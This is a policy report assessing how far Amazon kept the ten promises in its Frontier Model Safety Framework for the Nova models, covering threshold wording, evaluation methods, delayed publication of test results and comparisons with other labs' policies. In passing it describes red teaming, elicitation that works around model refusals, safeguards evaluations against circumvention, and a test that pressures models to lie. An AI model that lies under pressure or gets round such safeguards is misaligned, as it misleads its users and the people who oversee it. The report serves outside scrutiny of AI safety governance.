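# Amazon's Adherence to Its Frontier Model Safety Framework for the Nova Models

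## The Nova models and the safety framework Amazon wrote for them

Amazon Nova is a family of AI models that Amazon builds and sells, mostly to other businesses. The main ones take in text, images and video and reply in text, much like the models behind ChatGPT or Claude. Others produce pictures, short videos or speech. In February 2025, Amazon published its Frontier Model Safety Framework ("the framework"), a short document setting out how it would test its most capable models for severe risks and on what terms it would release them. A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model at or near the limit of what current systems can do. No law required Amazon to write the framework, but it had promised to do so at an international summit nine months earlier.

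### What Amazon sells, and to whom

Customers reach the Nova models through Amazon Bedrock, a service of Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Bedrock offers AI models from Amazon and other developers, including Meta, Mistral and Anthropic, in which Amazon is a major investor. The models run on Amazon's servers, and AWS charges customers by the token, a fragment of a word. Nova 2 Pro, the strongest text model in the second generation, cost $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, according to The Decoder's *Amazon's Nova 2 undercuts OpenAI and Google on price*. People can also use Nova directly on an Amazon website, according to Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report*.

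On both routes the model stays on Amazon's machines. This matters for safety because Amazon can screen inputs and outputs, cut off an abusive customer, or withdraw a model altogether.

When Amazon launched Nova 2 in December 2025, it said "tens of thousands" of companies were using Nova. It named Cisco, Siemens, Sumo Logic and Trellix as Nova 2 customers, with uses ranging from detecting computer intrusions to voice assistants. Reddit, Sony and Booking.com used Nova Forge, a service that lets a customer mix its own data into a partly trained Nova model and run the result on Bedrock. Reddit's variant moderates content, and its chief technology officer, Chris Slowe, said it was replacing several models.

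### From Seoul to Paris

Amazon was one of sixteen companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge, at an international AI safety summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each company agreed to decide in advance what level of severe risk from its models would be intolerable, to explain how it would test for that risk and keep it below that level, and not to develop or release a model if it could not do so. Each also agreed to publish a framework covering these points before the next summit, in France.

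That summit met in Paris in February 2025, and Amazon published its framework the same month. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2025) opens by citing the Seoul pledge and acknowledging comments made during drafting by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, a non-profit that specialises in testing AI systems). Its central commitment is narrower than the Seoul one in a single respect. Amazon promises not to deploy a model above a danger level without safeguards, but does not promise to stop developing it. Neither document sets a penalty for breaking its commitments, so the value of Amazon's promise depends largely on whether outsiders can see if the company keeps it.

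Amazon says it assesses Nova models against the danger levels in its safety framework and adds safeguards before deploying any model that reaches one. It wrote this in its submission to the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, through which AI developers describe their risk practices to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

### How the framework works

Amazon's framework defines a danger level, called a Critical Capability Threshold, for each of three areas of risk. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, the threshold is roughly the ability to coach a non-expert through making and using such a weapon. For cyberattacks, it is the ability to help a moderately skilled attacker find valuable new software flaws and automate their exploitation. For AI research, it is the ability to replace human researchers and run the development of dangerous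 new models without them. Amazon describes the thresholds in words, without test scores, so people at Amazon must judge whether a set of results shows that a model has crossed one.

Amazon then tests the model during training and again before release. If the model reaches a threshold, Amazon must add measures that keep users from drawing out the dangerous ability, such as filters on requests and answers, and security against theft of the model's parameters, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Amazon also tests the protected model, and senior executives decide whether to release it, with release delayed if the protections fall short.

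Amazon lists three main methods of testing. The cheapest is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a score. AWS's *Amazon Nova Premier, our most capable model for complex tasks* (2025) reports that the model scored 87.4% at release on MMLU, a benchmark of undergraduate-level knowledge. Benchmarks for dangerous abilities use questions about laboratory methods or software flaws. They let testers compare models on equal terms, but a high score shows knowledge, and building a weapon takes more than knowledge.

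In red teaming, testers try to make a model produce harmful output. Amazon uses its own staff, outside vendors, specialist firms and academics for this. The method can expose failures that a fixed list of questions would miss, but the results depend heavily on who the testers are and how long they spend.

An uplift study is a controlled comparison of people who have the model with people who do not. "Uplift" is how much better people do a harmful task with the model than with other available tools, such as internet search. Suppose testers give forty volunteers a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory task, and let twenty of them use the model while the other twenty have only a search engine. If five succeed with the model and two without it, the uplift is

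$$\frac{5}{20} - \frac{2}{20} = 15 \text{ percentage points.}$$

Chance alone could easily produce the gap with groups that small. Uplift studies come closest to testing what Amazon's CBRN and cyber thresholds describe, since both thresholds concern help to a person. They are also the slowest and most expensive kind of test.

Amazon tests what a model can do separately from how well it is protected. A maximal capability evaluation measures the most the model can do in a dangerous area. A model may refuse a dangerous question that it could answer, so testers have to work around refusals and give the model good instructions and tools. This is called elicitation, and if testers do too little of it, the model looks safer than it is. A safeguards evaluation comes afterwards and tests whether the added protections hold against someone trying to get past them. A model can show dangerous capabilities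 and still have protections that hold, in which case Amazon has to rely entirely on those protections.

### From the first Nova models to Ergo

- **December 2024.** Amazon unveiled the first Nova models, as The Decoder's *Amazon reportedly scales back its Nova AI models* recounts. The framework did not yet exist.
- **February 2025.** Amazon published the framework.
- **30 April 2025.** AWS released Nova Premier, then its most capable model.
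- **2 December 2025.** AWS released Nova 2 Lite, a cheap general model, and Nova 2 Sonic, for spoken conversation. Amazon gave Nova Forge customers early access to the larger Nova 2 Pro and to Nova 2 Omni, which also generates images.
- **28 July 2026.** Business Insider reported that Amazon was winding down most of its flagship Nova models.
- **1 December 2026.** Amazon released Ergo, a new model outside the Nova line.

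Business Insider, citing unnamed insiders, described a decision about the models' development. *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some staff described Premier, Omni, the video generator Reel and the image generator Canvas as in "keep the lights on" mode, with support for existing customers but no further priority. Resources were moving to Frontier Model Research, a group under Pieter Abbeel, who had joined Amazon through its 2024 acquisition of the robotics startup Covariant. An Amazon spokesperson told Reuters that the company was still investing in frontier research and in the Nova models its customers rely on, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Amazon winds down most flagship AI models in strategy overhaul*.

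AWS's records confirm part of this and show that the formal retirements began earlier. On Bedrock, a model first spends at least six months as "Legacy", closed to new customers, and then reaches "end of life", after which requests to it fail. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* lists Canvas, Reel and the first Sonic as Legacy from March 2026, four months before the press report, with end of life in September. The models' status in late 2026 was as follows.

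| Model | What it does | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Micro, Lite, Pro | First-generation text models, in rising order of ability | Available, no retirement notice |
| Nova 2 Lite | Low-cost model for everyday business tasks | Available, no retirement notice |
| Nova 2 Sonic | Spoken conversation | Available, no retirement notice |
| Nova Multimodal Embeddings | Turns documents and media into numbers for search | Available, no retirement notice |
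| Nova Premier | Complex tasks; training smaller models | End date of 14 September 2026 |
| Nova Canvas, Nova Reel, first Nova Sonic | Images, video, speech | Ended in September 2026 |
| Nova 2 Pro, Nova 2 Omni | Larger second-generation models | Early access from December 2025; no end date found for either |

The "available" rows combine AWS's April 2026 list of its Bedrock models with its retirement tables from early November, which showed no remaining Amazon model awaiting retirement. Nova 2 Pro and Omni were missing from the April list. eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* (2026) rightly cautions that Omni's reported maintenance mode is not a confirmed shutdown. So "most of Nova" overstates the number of retirements. Amazon kept the smaller and cheaper models and set an end date for the most capable one it had put on general sale.

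AWS's records conflict on Premier's launch and end dates. The *Nova Premier* card gives the September end date, and eWeek found the same date in AWS's schedule in July, but by November AWS listed Premier in neither its table of scheduled retirements nor its table of completed ones. The card also dates the launch to 31 October 2025, six months after AWS's own release notice in April. The April date is more credible, because AWS guarantees a model at least twelve months on Bedrock, and a model launched at the end of October could not have an end date the following September. The launch date matters because Amazon promised to publish safety information in connection with each launch.

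Unlike Nova, Ergo was released with open weights, so anyone can download, run and alter its parameters. Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* describes it as the first open-weight model Amazon had developed in-house. It is also available on Bedrock. Moore's *AWS unveils Ergo, its US-made, open-weight AI model* reports that Peter DeSantis, the executive who presented Ergo, said Amazon had gone quiet on new models because it needed time to retool.

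### How far Nova stood from the frontier

Nova never led the field. Amazon counted Nova 2 Pro as "equal or better" than OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on 8 of 16 benchmarks and than Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview on 8 of 18, so Google's model won outright on the other ten. The Decoder reported that the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis put Nova 2 Pro near the top group but behind the leaders, and Techzine's *AWS turbocharges AI efforts* (2025) called AWS an underdog in models. A year later, even Ergo trailed competitors on some benchmarks. Amazon's *Introducing Amazon Ergo* (2026) gave it 65.4 on an internal software-engineering benchmark, against 85.3 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 80.8 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On Terminal-Bench Science, Ergo scored 21.3 against their 61.2 and 67.9. It narrowly beat both on another coding benchmark, DeepSWE, with 74.2 against 71.3 and 71.2, but Amazon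 ran all three comparisons itself. The Nova models still on sale are older than Ergo, and Amazon had pitched the newest text model among them, Nova 2 Lite, against its rivals' small models of 2025, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini.

Because Nova is well behind the leading models, it is less likely to reach a danger level, and a verdict that it stayed below one is easier to believe. For the same reason, such a verdict is little evidence of whether Amazon would hold back a model that did reach one. Amazon also measures uplift against other publicly available tools. It gives internet search as its example and does not say whether rival AI models count. If they do, a model weaker than its rivals could add almost no uplift by definition, however much information it could provide.

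## What the framework promises, and which promises can be checked

The framework is eight pages long, and the last three describe security practices that Amazon already had. The first five contain ten promises, mixed in with statements about current practices. For example, Amazon writes that it works with specialist firms and academics on red teaming, but this does not commit it to doing so for the next model.

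1. Amazon tests new frontier models "on an ongoing basis", including during training and before deployment.
2. Amazon will re-test a deployed model before any major update that could "meaningfully enhance underlying capabilities".
3. Amazon will use a range of test methods, automated and manual, that match the thresholds as closely as possible.
4. Amazon will run both a maximal capability evaluation and a safeguards evaluation on its frontier models before deployment.
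5. Amazon will not deploy a model that reaches a threshold until it has added appropriate safeguards, and will hold the model back for longer if tests show that the safeguards fall short.
6. Amazon will protect the parameters and guardrails of such a model against unauthorised access.
7. The testing team will report any evaluation that exceeds a threshold to the senior vice president over the team that built the model, the chief security officer and legal counsel.
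8. Senior leaders will approve the safeguards before deployment and review the safeguards evaluation when they decide whether to release.
9. Amazon will publish information about its safety and security evaluation in connection with the launch of each frontier model.
10. Amazon will revisit the framework at least once a year and update it as necessary.

Two entries depend on how the text is read. Promise 1 is on the list because Amazon presents it as the procedure for all new frontier models, although it is written in the present tense. Promise 4 follows the governance section, which unconditionally requires both evaluations for frontier models. But an earlier passage describes the safeguards evaluation as a check on protections Amazon has added, so a model below every threshold arguably does not need one.

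Promises 5 to 7 and most of promise 8 apply only if a model reaches a threshold. If Amazon concludes that no model has, the framework requires no delay or report, and outsiders can't tell from Amazon's conduct whether it would have kept those promises. Whether Amazon complied then depends on whether its conclusion was right, which depends on how it worded the thresholds.

### What would count as crossing a threshold

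Each of the three thresholds is a single sentence, and a few words in it decide how hard the threshold is to cross.

A model crosses the CBRN threshold if its "expert-level, interactive instruction" would enable a non-expert to "reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon", and if that help goes materially beyond what public research and other tools offer. "Reliably" is the most demanding condition. If a model raised an amateur's chance of success from 1 in 100 to 10 in 100, the danger would grow tenfold, but Amazon could defensibly conclude that the model doesn't enable anyone to succeed reliably, because nine in ten amateurs would still fail. The model must also help with both production and deployment, so one that could coach someone through making an agent, but not through spreading it, would stay below the threshold.

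The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body in which Amazon takes part, reports in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) that most biological thresholds are slight variations on one idea: whether a model significantly helps people with little scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other resources. Amazon's threshold is harder to reach because it has "and" where the common one has "or", and because it adds "reliably".

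Amazon also differs from OpenAI and Google DeepMind in its baseline for uplift. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a collection of extracts from twelve companies' policies, shows that both competitors use fixed baselines. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. Amazon compares it with whatever else is publicly available, so if rival models count, its baseline rises every time a competitor releases a stronger one.

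The cyber threshold concerns help to a "moderately skilled actor", such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive hacking. A model would reach it more easily than a threshold written for novices, because moderately skilled people need less help. But it leaves out models that would help only experts. Microsoft's policy includes them, since its critical level covers a model that lets a well-resourced expert team carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets.

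Under Amazon's wording, the model must also help with both discovering "new, high-value vulnerabilities" and automating their "development and exploitation", which presumably means writing and running the attack code. A model that found serious flaws but left the attacks to a human would not meet this requirement. Neither would a model that automated attacks on known flaws, even if many systems were still unpatched. Amazon does not explain what makes a vulnerability high-value.

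The threshold for AI research is the highest of the three. A model reaches it only by "fully automating" the work of building and releasing frontier models, with no need for human researchers, and those new models must themselves pose severe risk. A model that did nearly all of a laboratory's work under the direction of a few people would not reach it. Other companies have set much lower thresholds. The version of Anthropic's policy that METR used set one at fully automating the job of an entry-level remote researcher. OpenAI set its "High" level at a model as useful as giving each of its researchers a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant.

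Those companies also have a higher threshold. OpenAI has two levels in each area, and Microsoft has four, from low to critical. Amazon has only one threshold, so a model just below it gets the same result as one far below it, and the framework requires no additional safeguards for the closer model.

### What the wording leaves open

Most of Amazon's promises apply only to frontier models, but it never defines the term. In the usual sense, Amazon could argue that no Nova model ever qualified. But Amazon uses the term more loosely. It called Ergo a "frontier" model although Ergo scored well below the best closed models on Amazon's internal software test, and it has described the framework as requiring a risk assessment of every release. It is fairer to hold Amazon to its own usage, under which it owed tests and published results for cheap models such as Nova 2 Lite as well as for its flagships.

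The first Nova models (Micro, Lite and Pro) were on sale before the framework existed, and Amazon promised to re-test deployed models only before a major update. It could therefore keep selling these models unchanged without ever testing them under the framework.

Amazon is equally vague about timing. It promises tests "on an ongoing basis" and before "major" updates, but does not say how often it will test or what counts as major. Anthropic's policy, in the version METR used, required a full assessment once a model had used four times the effective computing power of the last one assessed, or once six months of improvements had built up. Microsoft checks its models at least every six months. If either company disclosed the relevant dates and computing power, an outsider could tell whether it had met its commitment. Amazon's promise is hard to check this way because it sets no specific interval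 or threshold.

Amazon also varies its wording for release, writing "deployed" in some places and "publicly deployed" or "publicly released" in others. The difference matters for Nova 2 Pro and Nova 2 Omni, which Amazon gave Nova Forge customers early access to. Letting outside companies use a model on Amazon's service is deployment in any ordinary sense, but Amazon could say it was not a public release.

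Most importantly, the framework gives no test scores for its thresholds, so Amazon never commits to a result that would show a model had crossed one. It also does not define "appropriate" safeguards. The closest it comes is an example in which safeguards prevent malicious actors from *reliably* drawing out the dangerous ability, and protections that sometimes failed could meet that standard. Amazon can therefore decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and whether its safeguards are appropriate, after seeing the results, when it has a finished model to sell.

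Finally, the ban in promise 5 applies only to deployment, so Amazon may continue to train a model that has crossed a threshold, and its own staff may use it. This gap is fairly small for CBRN and cyber risks, because most of the people Amazon worries about are outside the company. But METR points out that further training is dangerous if the developer cannot protect the parameters from theft. Promise 6 partly covers this risk, because it applies as soon as a model reaches a threshold, whether or not Amazon plans to release it.

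For AI research the gap is much larger. A model that could build dangerous successors without human help would be a hazard inside Amazon's own laboratories, where a ban on deployment has no effect. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have rules that apply to internal development or use, and Amazon has no equivalent. OpenAI requires safeguards during development for any model at its "Critical" level, whatever its release plans. Google DeepMind requires a review before large-scale internal use of a model that has reached one of its AI research thresholds.

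### Against the Seoul pledge and other companies' policies

Amazon meets most of the commitments it made in Seoul. It set its intolerable levels of risk in advance, and it lists its tests and safeguards in general terms. The pledge refers to levels of risk, so a threshold without a test score doesn't breach it. But setting thresholds in advance is less useful if Amazon can decide later how to interpret them. Amazon clearly falls short in one respect, because it doesn't promise to stop development.

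In a December 2025 comparison of twelve companies' policies, METR similarly found that Amazon's contained eight of the nine elements it looked for. The missing element is a condition for halting development.

| Element | Policies that have it (of 12) | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Yes |
| Security for model parameters | 11 | Yes |
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 | Yes |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Yes |
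| Conditions for halting development | 8 | No |
| Full elicitation in tests | 7 | Yes |
| Timing of tests | 9 | Yes |
| Accountability | 12 | Yes |
| Updates to the policy | 12 | Yes |

Cohere, Naver and xAI also lacked a condition for halting development. Eight companies had one, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, which are more natural comparisons for a company of Amazon's size. The count reflects the policies at the time of METR's review, and Anthropic has since replaced the version METR used.

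A "yes" in METR's table means that an element is present, but Amazon's version can have little detail. On elicitation, METR cites only Amazon's promise to re-test before major updates and its statement that maximal evaluations determine the "outer bounds" of a model's abilities. Microsoft names its techniques, including fine-tuning (further training) on the dangerous skill and connecting the model to useful tools. OpenAI commits to testing a version of the model that almost never refuses. Amazon does not specify the methods a "maximal" evaluation requires, so it set no standard of its own for judging whether its tests were maximal.

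Accountability is similarly thin. One of the three people who receive the warning under promise 7 runs the team that built the model, and so has the most to lose from a delay. The other two are a useful check, but all three are Amazon employees. Anthropic's earlier policy promised that an outside party would review, roughly every year, whether the company had followed its own procedures. G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, promised a yearly external review of its framework. Amazon promised neither kind of review, and told the OECD that it uses independent outside expertise "where appropriate", which leaves the choice to Amazon.

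### The case for words over numbers

Amazon has good reasons to write its thresholds in words. Microsoft does the same, arguing that qualitative thresholds give it flexibility across different models while the understanding of these risks is still developing. Amazon adds that a single evaluation will usually not be enough to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Both points are right, because the danger lies in what a person could do with a model's help, and no existing test score measures that directly.

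Some companies do set numerical thresholds, but a precise threshold can be poorly chosen, and publishing it gives the company a reason to train towards it. METR names xAI and Magic, a startup that builds coding models, as the two that lean most heavily on benchmarks. One of xAI's conditions for release is that its model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry. Anyone with the test could check that figure, but it measures how often the model complies, not how much a determined person could learn from it. Another condition is a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on a test that pressures the model to lie, so a model that lied 49 times in 100 would pass. Magic made its full set of dangerous-capability tests depend on a score of 50% on a public coding benchmark, and reserved the right to raise the figure.

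Critics reply that commitments stated only in words leave a company to judge its own compliance. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a review of AI companies' safety practices, the Future of Life Institute complains that even the fuller frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories for "measurable" risk tiers.

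Flexible wording is a reasonable choice for 2025, but Amazon did not say how it would apply the words. It could answer this criticism without changing them by publishing, before it tests a model, the results that would lead it to conclude that the model had crossed a threshold. For an uplift study, that might be a gain of 20 percentage points over volunteers who have only internet search. Amazon could change the figure for the next model and explain why. G42 has a rule that would suit Nova particularly well. If a G42 model does worse on the relevant benchmarks than an outside model that evaluators have found to be definitely below a threshold, G42 presumes that its own model is below it too.

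### Four marks for judging the promises

Each of the ten promises can earn one of four marks.

- *Kept* means that public evidence shows Amazon doing what it promised, on time, for every model the promise covers. Amazon's own documents count as evidence, but a bare statement that it ran a test does not. The document has to give enough of the method and results for a reader to see what Amazon did.
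- *Partly kept* means that Amazon did it late, did it for only some of the models, or did something weaker than the words require.
- *Not kept* means that the promise came due and there is positive evidence that Amazon did not do it. Silence is enough only where Amazon promised to publish something.
- *Cannot be checked from outside* means that the deciding evidence is inside Amazon and neither the company nor a credible witness has made it public. A promise that may never have come due also gets this mark. It is no accusation.

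Where the framework's text has two possible readings, this report follows Amazon's later account of what the framework requires, or the plain meaning of the words if Amazon has given no such account.

The promises differ a great deal in how much an outsider can see.

| Promise | Evidence that could settle it | How far outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tests during training and before deployment | Dated results for each stage | Before deployment, if Amazon publishes; during training, hardly at all |
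| 2. Re-tests before major updates | New results alongside an announced update | Only for updates that Amazon announces |
| 3. Range of methods | A description of the tests | Well, where a technical report exists |
| 4. Both evaluations | Results of both, or outside testers' accounts | Well, where a technical report exists |
| 5. No deployment above a threshold without safeguards | Test results set against the threshold's wording | Partly, since Amazon interprets the wording |
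| 6. Protection of parameters and guardrails | A security audit, or a theft that becomes public | Mostly when it fails |
| 7. Reports to executives | Internal records | Not at all, without disclosure |
| 8. Approval by senior leaders | Internal records | Not at all, without disclosure |
| 9. Published information at launch | The document and its date | Fully |
| 10. Yearly review | A new version, or a statement that Amazon reviewed the old one | An update, fully; a review that changed nothing, only if Amazon announces it |

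Promise 7, which requires a report when an evaluation exceeds a threshold, shows how the marks work. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna et al., 2025) concluded that the model was safe for public release under Amazon's commitments. If no evaluation of Premier exceeded a threshold, the promise did not require a report for that model.

The promise would be rated "kept" only if Amazon showed that an evaluation exceeded a threshold and that the testing team told all three executives. Amazon could show this in the technical report for a model it released with additional safeguards. The rating would be "partly kept" if the warning reached the head of the development team but not the chief security officer. It would be "not kept" if the team found such a result and told none of the three, which internal documents or a credible former employee might reveal.

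The framework does not require Amazon to disclose that a warning took place. Outsiders cannot tell whether a model never crossed a threshold, its testers properly warned that it had, or managers suppressed the warning. Promise 7 is therefore rated "cannot be checked from outside". Amazon could easily change that by stating in each model card whether any evaluation exceeded a threshold and which executives reviewed the result.

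## Were test results published at each launch, and was the framework revised on time?

In Promise 9, Amazon committed to publishing safety information "in connection with the launch" of each frontier model. For its main text models, it published an outline on launch day and detailed results for two of them about two months later. For its speech models, it appears not to have published any conclusions under the framework. The yearly review in Promise 10 was due in February 2026, and no revised framework has appeared.

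### The record, release by release

Amazon often releases a model first as a preview, which only selected customers can use, and then makes it generally available to any AWS customer.

The table covers Nova models that Amazon released after publishing the framework and that can answer users or act for them. A "verdict" is Amazon's stated conclusion that a model is below the threshold in all three risk areas. The launch dates for March and April 2025, except Premier's, come from the wiki article *Nova (Amazon)* on systems-analysis.ru. The other dates come from Amazon and AWS.

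| Release | Date and status | Framework information on launch day | Framework information later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Act (operates a web browser) | Research preview in March 2025; generally available 2 December 2025 | None found | One sentence, 27 January 2026 |
| Nova Sonic (speech) | April 2025 | None found | None found |
| Nova Premier | 30 April 2025, generally available | Verdicts, no scores | Detailed paper, 7 July 2025 (68 days) |
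| Nova 2 Lite | 2 December 2025, generally available | Verdicts, no scores | Detailed paper, 27 January 2026 (56 days) |
| Nova 2 Pro | 2 December 2025, preview | Verdicts, no scores | None found |
| Nova 2 Omni | 2 December 2025, preview | Verdicts, no scores | None found |
| Nova 2 Sonic (speech) | 2 December 2025, generally available; updated March and May 2026 | None; ordinary red teaming only | None found |
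| Nova 2.5 Sonic (speech) | On sale by October 2026 | None found | None found |

AWS also publishes service cards, which describe a model's uses and limits. The framework gives them as an example of where the promised information could appear. The AWS page for Nova 2 Lite and AWS's *Nova 2 Sonic* each link to one. The table draws on Amazon's technical reports, papers, product pages and release notes, not on service cards, so if a speech model's service card gives a verdict under the framework, it would fill one of the table's gaps.

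The table leaves out Nova Multimodal Embeddings, which cannot generate instructions, and Nova Micro, Lite and Pro, which predate the framework. Amazon's own scores suggest that Nova Pro is less capable than Nova 2 Lite. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, Nova Pro scored 69.1% and Nova 2 Lite 80.9%. Amazon nevertheless described Nova Pro as its "most capable multimodal model" in a guide to the Nova range that it updated on 22 October 2026.

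### What the launch-day reports contained

The technical report that Amazon (2025) published with Premier on 30 April covers the framework in about a page. Each risk area gets one paragraph, which lists the tests, mentions anyone outside the development team who took part, and ends with Amazon's conclusion. Amazon named eight public benchmarks, including Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, but did not give Premier's score on any of them. It also mentioned uplift studies for CBRN and cyber risks but did not report the number of participants or the size of any effect.

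Amazon reported general capabilities in more detail. The same report has seventeen rows of scores, many with margins of error. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Premier scored 57.1%, with a margin of error of 6.9 points. Amazon could have reported the dangerous-capability benchmarks in the same way.

The report gives a little more detail on outside red teaming, but not the findings. Nemesys Insights, which assessed CBRN risk for Amazon, explored attacks on nuclear facilities, including insider sabotage and plutonium theft. The consultancy Deloitte tested scientific knowledge that could help someone develop a biological weapon.

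For Nova 2, Amazon issued one technical report on all four models (Lite, Pro, Omni and Sonic). The wiki article dates it to launch day, 2 December 2025, which is plausible because the report includes speed measurements from 26 November. The report's three framework paragraphs closely follow the ones for Premier and again give verdicts but no scores.

Amazon ran framework tests on Lite, Pro and Omni, but limited "detailed testing" and outside assessment to Lite and Pro. It then gave its verdicts for "Nova 2" as a whole, so readers cannot tell how close each model came to a threshold. Pro fixed 61.5% of the faults in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and Lite fixed 53.6%. Pro's distance from the thresholds therefore matters more, but Amazon has never published detailed results for it.

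Amazon wrote that its CBRN assessments had "concluded" that Premier was below the threshold, but it introduced the CBRN verdict for Nova 2 with the words "While we continue our assessments". So some testing was still under way when Nova 2 Lite went on general sale.

### What the detailed papers added

The detailed paper on Nova Premier appeared on 7 July 2025, 68 days after the model's launch. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) appeared on 27 January 2026, 56 days after Nova 2 Lite went on sale. Amazon staff wrote both papers.

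The January paper includes benchmark results, accounts of the tests with people, and a statement in METR's own words, all of which the launch report lacked. It also includes tests that Amazon had not mentioned at launch, such as the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to fix problems in laboratory work with viruses. Amazon either ran those tests after launch or left them out of the launch report.

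The most significant addition concerns radiological weapons. Krishna and colleagues reported that Nemesys Insights had found a meaningful uplift from Nova 2 Lite in the scientific and technical parts of planning a radiological attack, though Nemesys still placed the model below the CBRN threshold overall. Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and monitoring on the subject. It had mentioned none of this on launch day, when it wrote that deploying Nova 2 "does not pose an elevated security risk" in the CBRN area.

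Neither document gives the date of the finding or of the new filters. If both came before 2 December, Amazon's launch report omitted a result that had led the company to change the product. If they came afterwards, Amazon sold the model for a time without protections it later judged necessary, and finished an important test after release, although promise 4 requires the evaluations before deployment. The phrase "While we continue our assessments" makes the second case somewhat more likely, but it could equally refer to continuing work on Pro or Omni.

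According to AWS's *Model lifecycle*, Premier became a Legacy model on 13 March 2026, so new customers could adopt it for 317 days. Because of the delay, customers had Amazon's verdicts but not the test results behind them for the first 68 of those days.

### Whether two months is "in connection with the launch"

Amazon has a good case, based on the wording of its promise, that it kept its word on Premier and Nova 2 Lite. It promised "information about" its evaluation, which need not mean scores, and suggested service cards as a place for it. On launch day, customers could read which tests Amazon had used, which outsiders had taken part and what Amazon had concluded. The phrase "in connection with" is also looser than "at" or "before", so a detailed paper about a particular launch could count even if it came weeks later. There may also be good practical reasons for a delay, since outside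 assessors need time to approve what Amazon attributes to them, and someone has to check a paper on weapons tests for details that would help an attacker.

The case against Amazon is that companies deciding whether to build on a new model, and researchers who doubt Amazon's verdict, need the test results when the model goes on sale. Without them, they can only take Amazon's word. Amazon's staff described the July paper as the first comprehensive evaluation of Premier's critical risks, so customers had no comprehensive account for the first 68 days Premier was on sale.

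Amazon's later statements also favour prompt publication. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report*, dated 31 October 2025, Amazon told the OECD that its technical reports and model cards "are updated with each new release". In January 2026, Krishna and colleagues wrote that Amazon would publish safety reports on later Nova models "as they are made generally available". Nova 2 Lite did not meet that standard, because it was generally available at launch and its report came 56 days later.

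Amazon has the better argument on timing, because its launch reports contain information about the evaluations and came out on launch day. They lack scores, but that is a weakness in the promise, which Amazon worded loosely enough to satisfy with a page of verdicts. The two-month delay would have been much harder to defend if Amazon had published nothing before the detailed papers. The radiological finding is a separate problem, because a customer who read only the launch report would have had an incomplete picture of the risk Amazon had found or was about to find.

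### The releases without a report of their own

Amazon's January promise is more specific than the one in its framework because it refers to safety reports like the one on Nova 2 Lite. But it applies only once a model becomes generally available, and Nova 2 Pro and Nova 2 Omni seem never to have reached that stage. By October 2026, Amazon no longer included either in its guide to the Nova range. If Amazon never makes them generally available, the promise will never require a detailed report on them, even though outside companies have used both.

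There is a reasonable argument for publishing less about previews, because they reach fewer people and AWS knows who those people are. For example, Nova Forge customers had to ask their AWS account team for access to Omni, according to AWS's *Introducing Amazon Nova 2 Omni in Preview* (2025). A malicious stranger would find that much harder than opening an account.

The argument is weaker for Nova 2 Pro. AWS's *Announcing Amazon Nova 2 foundation models now available in Amazon Bedrock* (2025) presented the Pro preview, alongside Lite, as available that day. Amazon had also already tested Pro in detail and brought in outside assessors, so publishing the results would have taken little extra work. Those results would have covered the strongest text model in the Nova 2 family.

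The speech models are the clearest gap. Nova 2 Sonic went on general sale on the same day as Nova 2 Lite, and Amazon included it in the launch report, with scores for speech recognition, voice quality and speed. Amazon also adapted its automated red teaming to Sonic's spoken conversations, which could generously be read as information about a safety evaluation. But Amazon has not disclosed any framework evaluation of Sonic, although its staff have written that the framework requires a risk assessment of "every release".

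Amazon could reasonably argue that Sonic is too weak to reach any of the framework's thresholds. On IFBench, a test of following detailed instructions, Sonic scored 33.3% and Nova 2 Lite scored 70.8%. The scores are not strictly comparable, because Sonic heard the instructions as speech, but the gap is large. If Lite is below every threshold, Sonic probably is too. Amazon did not make this argument in its launch report, though one sentence would have been enough. The argument also needs some support, because the CBRN threshold concerns "interactive instruction", and a voice assistant that talks someone through a procedure is an obvious form of it.

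Amazon has since updated Nova 2 Sonic twice. According to AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Nova 2*, the March 2026 update made speech more accurate and faster, and the May update reduced speech errors such as misread phone numbers and a drifting voice. AWS installed the May update automatically between 21 and 28 May. AWS reported no safety evaluation in its notes on either update. This omission is probably consistent with promise 2, since a clearer voice does not make a model more knowledgeable.

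Amazon's January promise does appear to have come due for Nova 2.5 Sonic. *Amazon Nova Foundation Models*, AWS's main product page, lists improved reasoning, instruction-following and use of outside tools. Those are general abilities, and any customer can use the model on Bedrock. Yet neither the product page nor Amazon's October guide contains a framework verdict or a link to one. The product page makes only the general claim that AWS built the Nova models with "principles of" the framework, which customers can't check against test results.

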